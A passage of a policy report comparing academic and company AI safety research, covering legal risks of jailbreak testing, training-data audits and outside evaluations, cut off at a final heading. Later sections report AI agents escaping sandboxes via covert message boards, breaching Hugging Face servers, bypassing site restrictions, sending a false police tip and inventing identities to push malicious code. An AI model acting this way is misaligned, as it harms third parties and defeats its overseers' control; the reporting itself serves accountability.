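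Company researchers also use open-weight models. According to CSET, nearly 90% of the papers on open models had an academic author, about half had a company author, and roughly 35% had both. Legal caution at universities cannot explain why company researchers chose these models, although they may have had legal worries of their own.

Miller and colleagues also raise a problem with reproducibility. By the time the paper appeared, OpenAI had retired all three models whose sizes the DeepMind-led team published, so other researchers could not repeat those measurements.

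Either a commercial API or an open-weight model can be cheaper, depending on the size of the study. Suppose an API charges $10 per million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Sending 5,000 prompts, at 500 tokens each including the answer, would cost $25, much less than a suitable computer. An automated attack that makes 5,000 attempts of the same length at each of 200 forbidden requests would use 500 million tokens and cost $5,000. A laboratory that already owns the hardware could run that attack on an open-weight model for little more than the cost of electricity. Most of the open-weight models in the CSET sample were small enough to run on one or a few specialised processors.

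### What universities and companies study

A bibliometric study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), allows a broader comparison. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading US universities. It classifies 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, and credits each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors.

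On that measure, the universities produced 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527, but the companies' papers received about 120,000 citations, compared with 79,000 for the universities'. Companies also devoted 16% of their output to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. The difference could mean that something holds academics back from safety research, but it could equally reflect the wide range of other subjects that university researchers study.

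Strauss and colleagues found that about 6% of the academic papers and 4% of the corporate ones dealt with high-risk subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine and copyright. The difference is small, but the academic share should be the lower one if legal caution kept academics away from products in public use. On misinformation, the universities published the equivalent of 53 papers and the companies eight.

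This is weak evidence against a chilling effect, because companies have their own reasons to avoid such subjects. A developer that publishes a study of its chatbot's harms may give evidence to people who want to sue it. Academics and companies could therefore both be publishing too little. Strauss and colleagues think independent researchers lack data on how people use AI products, and recommend liability protection as part of the remedy.

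Copyright had the fewest papers, with the equivalent of three from universities and two from companies. Earlier disputes suggest that tests for copied material carry more legal risk than ordinary jailbreaks, and a shortage of academic papers would be consistent with that. But the count relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, such as "copyright law" and "copyrighted material". The abstract of the ChatGPT training data study contains none of these keywords, although its findings matter to copyright owners, so the real number of relevant papers is probably higher.

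The dataset also cannot settle the question of targets, because it has no category for jailbreaks or model extraction and does not record whether a paper tested a commercial product or an open-weight model. All six universities in it are prominent research institutions, so it has no information about smaller ones, where a cautious office might matter more.

### A count that could isolate legal caution

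A more useful count would start with studies in which researchers jailbreak models using only prompts, because these can be done on either commercial or open-weight models. Researchers could use the CSET team's distinction to exclude papers that needed the weights. For each remaining paper, they would record the authors' employers, the models tested, the number of queries and any reason given for choosing those models. They should also exclude companies' tests of their own products, because those need no outside permission.

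The next step would be to compare university and company teams whose studies cost about the same. In this invented example, a study is cheap if running it on a commercial model would cost less than $500.

| Type of study | University papers testing a commercial model | Company papers testing another company's commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 70 of 100 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Expensive | 20 of 80 (25%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
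| All | 90 of 180 (50%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |

In this example, university teams test commercial models 23 percentage points less often than company teams overall. Among cheap studies, where price should hardly matter, the gap is only 10 points. Much of the overall gap would therefore come from university teams avoiding large API bills rather than from legal fear.

The remaining 10 points could have other causes. University teams may care more about reproducibility, for instance, so the count should also record whether the developer offered a fixed version of the model that others could test later. If company researchers are just as worried about a rival's terms, both groups will avoid its products, and the gap will shrink even though legal caution is strong. Comparing commercial models with each other would help detect this shared caution. If two chatbots have similar prices, abilities and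 public use, but one developer suspends testers far more often, a shortage of papers about that developer's chatbot would point to caution.

The researchers could then ask people whose papers tested only open-weight models why they left out commercial ones, without suggesting any answers. Some will remember a warning from a university lawyer, and others will say they already had Llama running on the laboratory's computers.

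## Audits of training data

The main legal risk in a data audit comes from what the auditor ends up holding. Criminal law forbids possessing sexual images of children, copyright law restricts copying books, photographs and films, and data protection law restricts handling information about identifiable people. Copyright and data protection law make some allowance for research, but US criminal law on abuse images makes almost none.

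### The Stanford audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The German nonprofit LAION, which compiled it, stressed that it contains no images (LAION, 2023), so users have to download them from the links. Developers trained the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney partly on this data. Hundreds of academic projects also used it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

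The audit began with a tip to the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that later lost its election work amid lawsuits and political pressure. The observatory told Tech Policy Press that the tip came from an outsider who thought the dataset contained problematic images and had been unable to get anyone to act. The team already had access to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that checks images against known abuse material, but found no matches in a first sample of links. From about September 2023, it took samples that seemed more likely to contain such images.

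PhotoDNA turns each image into a fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of images that child protection organisations have already identified. The person running the check can learn whether an image matches without looking at it. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined this with exact file matching, searches for similar images and automatic classifiers. Those searches and classifiers could flag images that had not already been identified, so someone authorised to view them had to confirm them.

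The researchers did not view abuse content, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported the links to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child abuse. The Canadian charity confirmed which images showed abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected images, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008, or 31%. The rest may also have included abuse images, since some of the links may have stopped working before anyone could check them.

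LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard about the report from Bloomberg instead of from Stanford, and argued that researchers should warn the organisation responsible first, as they do with security flaws. The outsider's earlier complaints had produced no result, though it is unclear whether LAION received them.

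A cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024 with about 5.5 billion links. LAION had compared its records with hash lists from Stanford, the Canadian charity and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008, without opening any of them. LAION called 2,236 an upper limit and thought many of the links were dead, but the limit applies only to images those organisations already knew about.

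Few university laboratories could have repeated the audit. Stanford had access to PhotoDNA and a partner that could verify images, and the team could submit links for scanning because LAION had published them.

### Datasets that laboratories already hold

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. A laboratory that downloaded a random 12.8 million of the original dataset's 5.8 billion images would still have received, on average, about two of the 1,008 confirmed abuse images.

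A second case involved NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abuse material or other harmful images of minors. Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data, had offered the collection since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited NudeNet, used its data, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined, 13 had used the images themselves.

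Universities evidently did not stop those 13 projects, and legal caution does not seem to have deterred researchers from using NudeNet. A charity rather than a university checked what the dataset contained. The charity now wants ethics boards to ask where AI researchers get their data and to require reasonable steps to keep abuse images out.

### Why US law leaves testers exposed

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess sexual images of children, with a maximum of ten years in prison for a typical first offence. It has no general exception for research. A narrow defence protects someone who had fewer than three images, promptly destroyed or reported them, and let nobody except the police see them. An auditor who sets out to collect hundreds of images could not use this defence, though it might help a student who comes across one by accident.

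The word "knowingly" also gives universities a reason not to audit their datasets. A laboratory that has never checked its copy can say it did not know what was there. Once an audit finds a match, the laboratory knows and has to act at once. A university lawyer could reasonably tell researchers to delete an old dataset without examining it. That would protect the university but reveal nothing about the models already trained on the data.

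Testing whether a model can produce abuse images is harder still, because a successful test creates such an image. Federal law covers computer-generated abuse images that look like photographs of real children, and companies have no exemption for testing either. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Tech Policy Press that AI companies "may sincerely want to make their models better but they face legal risk". Arkansas has made an exception for adversarial testing in state law, but it doesn't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

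Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour for companies that red team their models. She also suggests that the Justice Department publish a letter promising not to prosecute such work, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022. Either measure would help academics only if its wording included them. Until then, they can run safer studies, such as measuring how often a text filter blocks a request while the image generator is switched off, but that generally requires the developer's cooperation.

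A general counsel therefore has good reason to refuse to let a student generate or collect such images. The penalty is prison, good motives are no defence, and the university cannot take the punishment on the student's behalf.

### The UK's authorised testers

Writing for the British government, Home Office minister Hanson (2025) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tested whether AI could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The amendments, which apply across the UK, let the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to specified offences.

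The resulting Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It also makes it an offence to possess an AI model optimised to produce child abuse images. Ministers may permit "relevant organisations" to hold such models for purposes such as testing what the models can do, according to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The Act does not itself authorise anyone. In July, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF, noted that only some provisions had come into force. No regulations setting up the testing defence appear to have followed by early December 2026.

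It is also unclear whether universities will qualify. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) described the expected testers as technology companies and child protection charities. The power to authorise a "person" seems wide enough to include a university, but a professor who tested in good faith without authorisation could not rely on the defence.

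English law already has a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing abuse images. In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), which concerned a lecturer at the University of Bristol, the High Court accepted that genuine research could qualify but told courts to be sceptical of such claims. The defence does not cover making an image, and English courts have held that deliberately downloading one counts as making it. The defence would therefore be of little use to someone who prompts an image generator. Authorisation could remove the risk of prosecution for a few approved institutions, and would help most if at least one of them published its results.

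### Personal data in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023, is a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion links to captioned images. Its curators meant it for academic research, though the licence also permits commercial use. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues audited a random 0.1% sample of 12.8 million entries, which they downloaded in April 2025. They used software to flag possible personal information, then checked the flagged items by hand.

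The sample contained passports, driving licences, social security numbers, and credit cards with their security codes. Some entries concerned children, including their birth certificates and health status. A keyword search found 805 images of legible CVs or cover letters that were not obvious fakes. The team matched 168 of them to a real person's online presence, such as a LinkedIn profile. Since the sample was one-thousandth of the dataset, this suggests the full dataset has about 168,000 such documents, with a likely range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some CVs and the team couldn't match people with private profiles.

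The dataset's curators had tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues examined 100,000 images and found 854 with human faces that the blurring tool had missed. At that rate, the full dataset would contain at least 100 million images with unblurred faces, although most of the missed faces were small and of low quality.

According to the legal analysis, CommonPool clearly contains personal data, but the consequences depend on who uses it and where. Unlike the GDPR, California's privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses above a certain size and excludes much "publicly available" information. Oregon's law has a similar exclusion but can cover nonprofits, and it requires consent for using young children's data. When CommonPool came out, neither state law would probably have covered a US university that only compiled the dataset, but one or both might have covered a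 large company that trained a model on it.

In the United States, privacy law can restrict academics less than companies. European researchers have less freedom, because the GDPR applies to an auditor who merely downloads a dataset's images. The University of Washington's ethics board decided that the CommonPool audit was not human subjects research. The team still kept the images on a secure server and altered the details of its published examples so that readers could not trace the people in them.

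Two of the paper's six authors were at the University of Washington's law school. Unlike a general counsel asked for permission, a lawyer who co-authors a study shares the credit if it succeeds. This may be a practical model for other universities with law schools, though such co-authors cannot approve the study on the university's behalf.

### Recovering books from commercial models

When a developer keeps its training data private, researchers can sometimes use the model's answers to show what the data contains. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a book each of four commercial models would reproduce in long, nearly word-for-word passages. The tests ran in August and September 2025. All four authors were at Stanford, one of them also at Yale.

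| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

These figures are the best results for one book, and the team used different settings for each model, so they are not a fair ranking of the models. The team tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the text. It recovered almost all of four books from Claude, two of them still in copyright. A low figure does not prove that a book was missing from the training data, because a model may have trained on a text without memorising it.

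The researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. All but xAI acknowledged the message. By 29 November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chatbot, although the researchers do not claim that their study was the reason. The attack still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended. The researchers published full comparisons only for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are out of copyright.

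This study is evidence against a strong chilling effect, though Stanford, like the universities behind the earlier extraction studies, is unusually well resourced. The team ran the tests and named the products even though two of the four models required jailbreaks and the results could help copyright owners in court. In two American cases, against Anthropic and Meta, the judges had noted that the plaintiffs did not show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. A German court has since ruled that both a model's memorised text and its output can infringe copyright, but that case is under appeal.

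### Pirated books and who could afford the risk

Companies have taken copyright risks that a university would be very unlikely to approve. In 2020 Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, included it in the Pile, a larger public dataset that both companies and academics used to train models. In August 2023 the site hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish group representing copyright owners.

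Anthropic downloaded Books3 and then millions more books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training its models on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. That September, the same month it announced $13 billion in new investment, the company agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. Meta, which had also used pirated books, won its case in June 2025 because the authors suing it had not presented enough evidence of harm to the market for their books.

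A university that had copied all of Books3 and settled at the same rate would have owed about $590 million. Few universities could pay that, and none could recover the money through chatbot sales.

But US law gives universities protections that Anthropic lacked. Copyright owners can often claim statutory damages, normally at least $750 per work, without proving a loss. Courts must waive those damages if a nonprofit university, or an employee doing their job, copied a work with reasonable grounds to believe that this was fair use. State universities are also generally immune from copyright damages, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020).

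Neither protection would fully remove a university's legal risk. A reasonable belief in fair use would be hard to show if researchers knowingly downloaded the data from a pirate site, particularly since the 2025 ruling. The waiver covers copying but not distributing, so publishing a dataset is riskier than keeping one for a private study. A student who is not employed by the university might not be covered, and a court could still order everyone to delete the data.

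Universities have taken large copyright risks before. Several contributed millions of scanned library books to HathiTrust, a shared digital library. The Authors Guild sued in 2011, and in 2014 an appeals court held that making the books searchable was fair use. The universities had lawful print copies, though, and did not let the public read scans of books still in copyright.

A university could therefore have taken some of the same legal risks as Anthropic, especially by copying books privately for research, but it would have had much less reason to, because the benefit would have been a few papers. An auditor also needs to do far less than a developer. A researcher with a copy of the Books3 files could see which authors were in it without training a model or sharing the books. The best-known audit of Books3 was by a journalist, Alex Reisner, who identified more than 170,000 of its titles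 for *The Atlantic* in 2023. Now that the collection has been withdrawn, academics cannot easily check or extend his work without going to a pirate source.

### Exceptions for text mining

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of text, images or film. Section 1201 normally bars researchers from breaking the digital lock on an e-book to do this, but an exemption allows it for books and films. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* says that the researcher must be affiliated with a university, have a lawfully obtained copy and keep the collection secure. Since 2024, researchers at other nonprofit universities have also been able to use an existing collection for new projects through a secure connection, but they may not download a copy.

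The exemption lets scholars use AI as a tool for text mining, but the Copyright Office declined to address whether they may train generative AI on collections built under it. A trade association that reasonably believes a collection includes its members' works can ask the university to disclose its security measures. During the last review, some associations sent researchers such requests with a two-week deadline, which the Register of Copyrights considered unreasonable. No university had reported a security breach. Such requests could make a university more reluctant to host a collection, even if the exemption allows it.

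The Association of Research Libraries reported in October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption. Renewal would help an auditor build a lawful collection of books to compare with a model's answers. It would not give the auditor a right to see the developer's data or excuse the use of pirated copies.

European law goes further for universities. Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text mining if they have lawful access, and contracts cannot override that right. Article 4 lets anyone do so, including companies, unless the copyright owner has opted out. In 2024 a Hamburg court applied Germany's research exception to LAION and rejected a photographer's claim over its copying of one of his pictures.

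*Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons' response to a European Commission consultation, says that uncertainty about both articles is harming research in the public interest. It asks for a clear right to share a study's datasets so that others can reproduce the study, and for an exception that allows partnerships with companies. Without a right to share, one European team may be able to audit a dataset lawfully while another cannot check the result on the same files.

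### Secrecy as a barrier to audits

Secrecy limits audits of leading commercial models more than legal caution does. Stanford researchers could audit LAION-5B and Hong's team could audit CommonPool because the datasets' compilers had published them. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) described the LAION-5B findings as an extreme example of developers' wider failure to keep or share clear records of their training data. LAION points out that even the developers of the open-weight models Llama, Mistral and Gemma let people download the models but not the training data.

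Academics cannot search the training data behind ChatGPT or Claude because the developers have not published it, and this would remain true even if every university promised to defend any data audit. If the developers did publish their datasets, academics could start looking for personal information and copyrighted books under existing rules, which already leave room for such research, especially in the United States. Criminal law would still be the main obstacle to searching for abuse images.

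Companies keep their training data secret partly because of their own legal caution. A developer that publishes its dataset gives copyright owners and privacy regulators evidence to use against it. LAION's openness led to bad publicity and left it without its main dataset for eight months. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit might encourage developers to disclose even less.

Courts and legislators can force some disclosure. Lawyers for The New York Times were able to search OpenAI's training data under controlled conditions because the newspaper had sued, an option few academics have. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. An auditor can learn from the summary which large collections and websites a developer used, but cannot use it to find a particular person's passport or an illegal image in the data.

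## What company researchers may do and what holds them back

Employees who jailbreak their own company's chatbot at work have the owner's permission, which removes most of the legal questions an academic faces. The company can waive its own terms of service. Its permission also counts as authorization under the CFAA, and Section 1201 does not apply when the copyright owner consents. But a company can authorize access only to its own computers, and in 2026 AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic reached computers belonging to other organizations.

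### What an employer can provide

Academics who test a commercial chatbot usually see only its answers. The company's own researchers may also be able to examine the model's weights, its hidden reasoning and, subject to privacy rules, what customers typed. In October 2025 OpenAI used customers' messages to estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Academics could not have produced that figure even with complete legal protection, because they did not have the conversations.

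A developer can also switch off the filters around a model. OpenAI (2026) said it tests hacking ability without the filters that block hacking requests in its public products, because it wants to measure the most a model can do.

Computing power also affects which studies researchers can do. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that Anthropic's models had reached the internet, then used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. If each of those contained 10,000 tokens, the review alone would cost a customer paying $3 per million tokens about $276,000.

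Company researchers also have lawyers who know the product, but the law itself gives them little advantage over university employees. California requires private employers, including Stanford as well as OpenAI, to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs. Students who are not employees aren't covered by that rule. The larger difference is how much the employer can afford. Anthropic could pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and stay in business.

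### The 2025 joint evaluation

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models, and each published its findings that August. Each gave the other API access with some external safeguards relaxed. All the models were already public. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI tested whether Claude obeyed its developer's instructions over a user's, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts and schemed against its overseers. In one test for invented facts, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated requests for help with drugs and weapons, but o3 behaved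 at least as well as Anthropic's own models in most respects.

Academics could have run many of these tests on the same models through an ordinary account, and Anthropic later released a free tool for the kind of automated testing it had used. But the filters would have been on, and academics would have risked suspension for trying to get past them. Academics would have found it much harder to get the relaxed safeguards. Each company had a model that the other wanted to test, and each knew that an unfair report could prompt one in return. A university has no model for a developer to test or criticise in return, so it would need to persuade the developer to give access as a favour.

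Even OpenAI's permission was narrow. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools in breach of the terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A company can lose an account just as a student can, but OpenAI's safety testers had an agreement that remained in place after the dispute.

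### Evaluators who work by agreement

Some outside evaluators get access that few academics have. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and received information about the model's hidden reasoning. In return, it signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff review and approve its report. METR disclosed this approval requirement. Many universities would hesitate to accept one, since a sponsor's veto over results conflicts with academic freedom and could prevent a doctoral student from sharing a thesis chapter.

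The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also depends largely on developers' cooperation. In its first published results, in May 2024, it reported that five models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it identified them only by colours, so readers did not learn which companies had made them. An academic working without an agreement could have named the products.

Evaluators can also help a company learn more about itself. Anthropic found one of its four known cases of unauthorised access while assembling transcripts to share with METR. According to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that four independent evaluators would monitor its testing before new models are released. That same day, California sued the company over its testing.

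The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without the developer's consent and appoint independent experts to help. An academic appointed as an expert would have legal authority to test the model, but would be working for the regulator and could not freely choose the question.

### Access by application

Developers now offer some of their least restricted models to approved organisations. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic says the two products are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has a similar programme for cybersecurity and gave Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, access after the July incident.

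These programmes could help a university medical school or security laboratory, but they suit some safety research less well. A team studying whether the public can get past Fable's safeguards has to test Fable, and permission to use Mythos would not necessarily cover that. A team with permission to test both could measure how much the safeguards contribute, since the underlying model is the same. Because the applicant is an organisation, a student would probably also need a supervisor's support and a signature from the contracts office.

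### What company researchers give up

A company decides what its researchers publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. An employee told the newspaper that the company had stopped a paper that made its Gemini model look worse than rivals. The employee said it had also stopped a paper that exposed flaws in ChatGPT, because publishing it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said it publishes them after giving the affected company time to respond. DeepMind has published research on attacks against ChatGPT, which partly supports the denial, but this doesn't show what else the company held back.

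Trade secrets restrict what an employee can reveal, even about serious flaws. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to disclose information about their training data, which the company called valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). An xAI employee could search a dataset that no academic can see but might be sued for publishing the results. US law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected crime to the government or a lawyer, but it does not give them a general right to publish a paper.

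Companies are also reluctant to test competitors' systems without permission, as the Google-led extraction study suggests. They face contractual bans on building competing products, and a published attack may look like marketing.

Companies also have to consider competition law, which barely affects academics. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and injured parties can sue for three times their losses. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, two universities that share jailbreak results do not compete in the market for AI models. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security risks.

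The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a newly discovered jailbreak is similar to sharing information about computer attacks. US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that such sharing was unlikely to be a problem if companies designed the exchange properly. An agreement to delay new models until they pass a safety test would be riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A new law could spare companies from having to guess how a court would treat a similar defence for AI, but a broad exemption could let the largest developers use safety rules to protect themselves from competition from smaller ones. OpenAI and Anthropic completed their joint evaluation without such a law, so the uncertainty does not prevent all cooperation.

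### OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face's servers

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The agents were not supposed to have general internet access, but they could download software through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory and exploited it to reach the internet.

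An internal team saw signs of both in late May. When the service failed in early July, the managers handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing.

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. Researchers at UC Berkeley, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University helped design it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents searched for the answers elsewhere. They regained internet access on 8 July, found exposed passwords and keys for Hugging Face two days later, and then used previously unknown flaws to run code on its servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging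 Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* According to OpenAI's August account, its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company disclosed its role on 21 July. California's complaint instead says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in both accounts Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

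Hugging Face's chief executive responded by thanking OpenAI for its collaboration. But MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that by 4 August, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records. California opened an investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI at about the same time, alleging that it broke California's computer crime law by knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's systems without permission. The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out both claims. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

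California's own suit followed on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about how carefully it ran its tests. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, repayment of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $200,000. If it instead counted each person OpenAI misled, the total would be far larger. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces.

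Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling by early December, and no prosecution is publicly known. The CFAA is hard to apply here because it generally requires intentional access. Alston & Bird (2026) advised that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would be committing a crime, but that the question is more complex when an autonomous agent does it. Prosecutors would probably have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the agents to enter another company's systems, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests anyone did.

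### Claude's actions on real websites

In July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth case. A testing partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation. In October, Anthropic reported a set of less serious incidents.

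On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four further kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. In most cases, Claude got around a restriction when it should have stopped.

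Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police were soon publicly involved. Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

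Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. No lawsuit or prosecution over the October disclosures appears to have followed.

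The conduct may have been legally serious even though no legal action followed. A token or fee requirement is much closer than a chatbot's refusal to the kind of gate the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*. An academic who deliberately wrote a program to get past such a requirement, or to run commands on a government server, would have a weaker defence under the CFAA than almost any jailbreak tester. Anthropic is protected mainly because nobody there told Claude to do it.

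### If a university had run the test

We can only infer what would have happened to a university, but AISI offers a close comparison. In late July 2026 it gave several models a hacking challenge, with internet access and without the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents acting against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms.

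AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, notified GitHub and helped it remove what the agents had left behind. It then published an account and planned an outside review by METR. No lawsuit against AISI is publicly known.

A university might not get the same patience. The agent's conduct closely resembles the University of Minnesota's Linux experiment, after which a senior maintainer banned the whole university. A university could say that its agent had acted without instructions, a defense the Minnesota team did not have, but the volunteers whose time the agent had wasted might not accept it.

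Criminal charges against the researchers would still be unlikely, since they too would have lacked intent. Civil claims would be a more realistic concern. California's rule against blaming an autonomous AI covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, so it could apply to a laboratory that only ran someone else's model. A plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the claim. In Britain and the EU, a university whose agents exposed personal data could also have to report it urgently. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a breach counts even without a human attacker.

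A consumer protection claim like the one against OpenAI would be harder to bring against a university. The OpenAI claim is based on what the company told customers and the public about the safety of its testing, and universities seldom make such promises about their laboratories.

A university would have less to offer the victim. OpenAI had security staff and outside investigators to help Hugging Face, and could give it access to powerful models for defence. A professor could apologise and perhaps list the agent's actions. The university's insurer might also dispute the claim. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) raises the question of whether insurers will treat an intrusion by an AI model as an ordinary cyber event.

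OpenAI can argue that the July incident was unprecedented, although California says it was foreseeable. A university that gave a capable model a hacking task and open internet access today could not plausibly claim it had no warning. Its researchers might then struggle to meet the conditions for indemnification, especially if a university lawyer had advised them to disconnect the test from the internet.

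### Less law or more money

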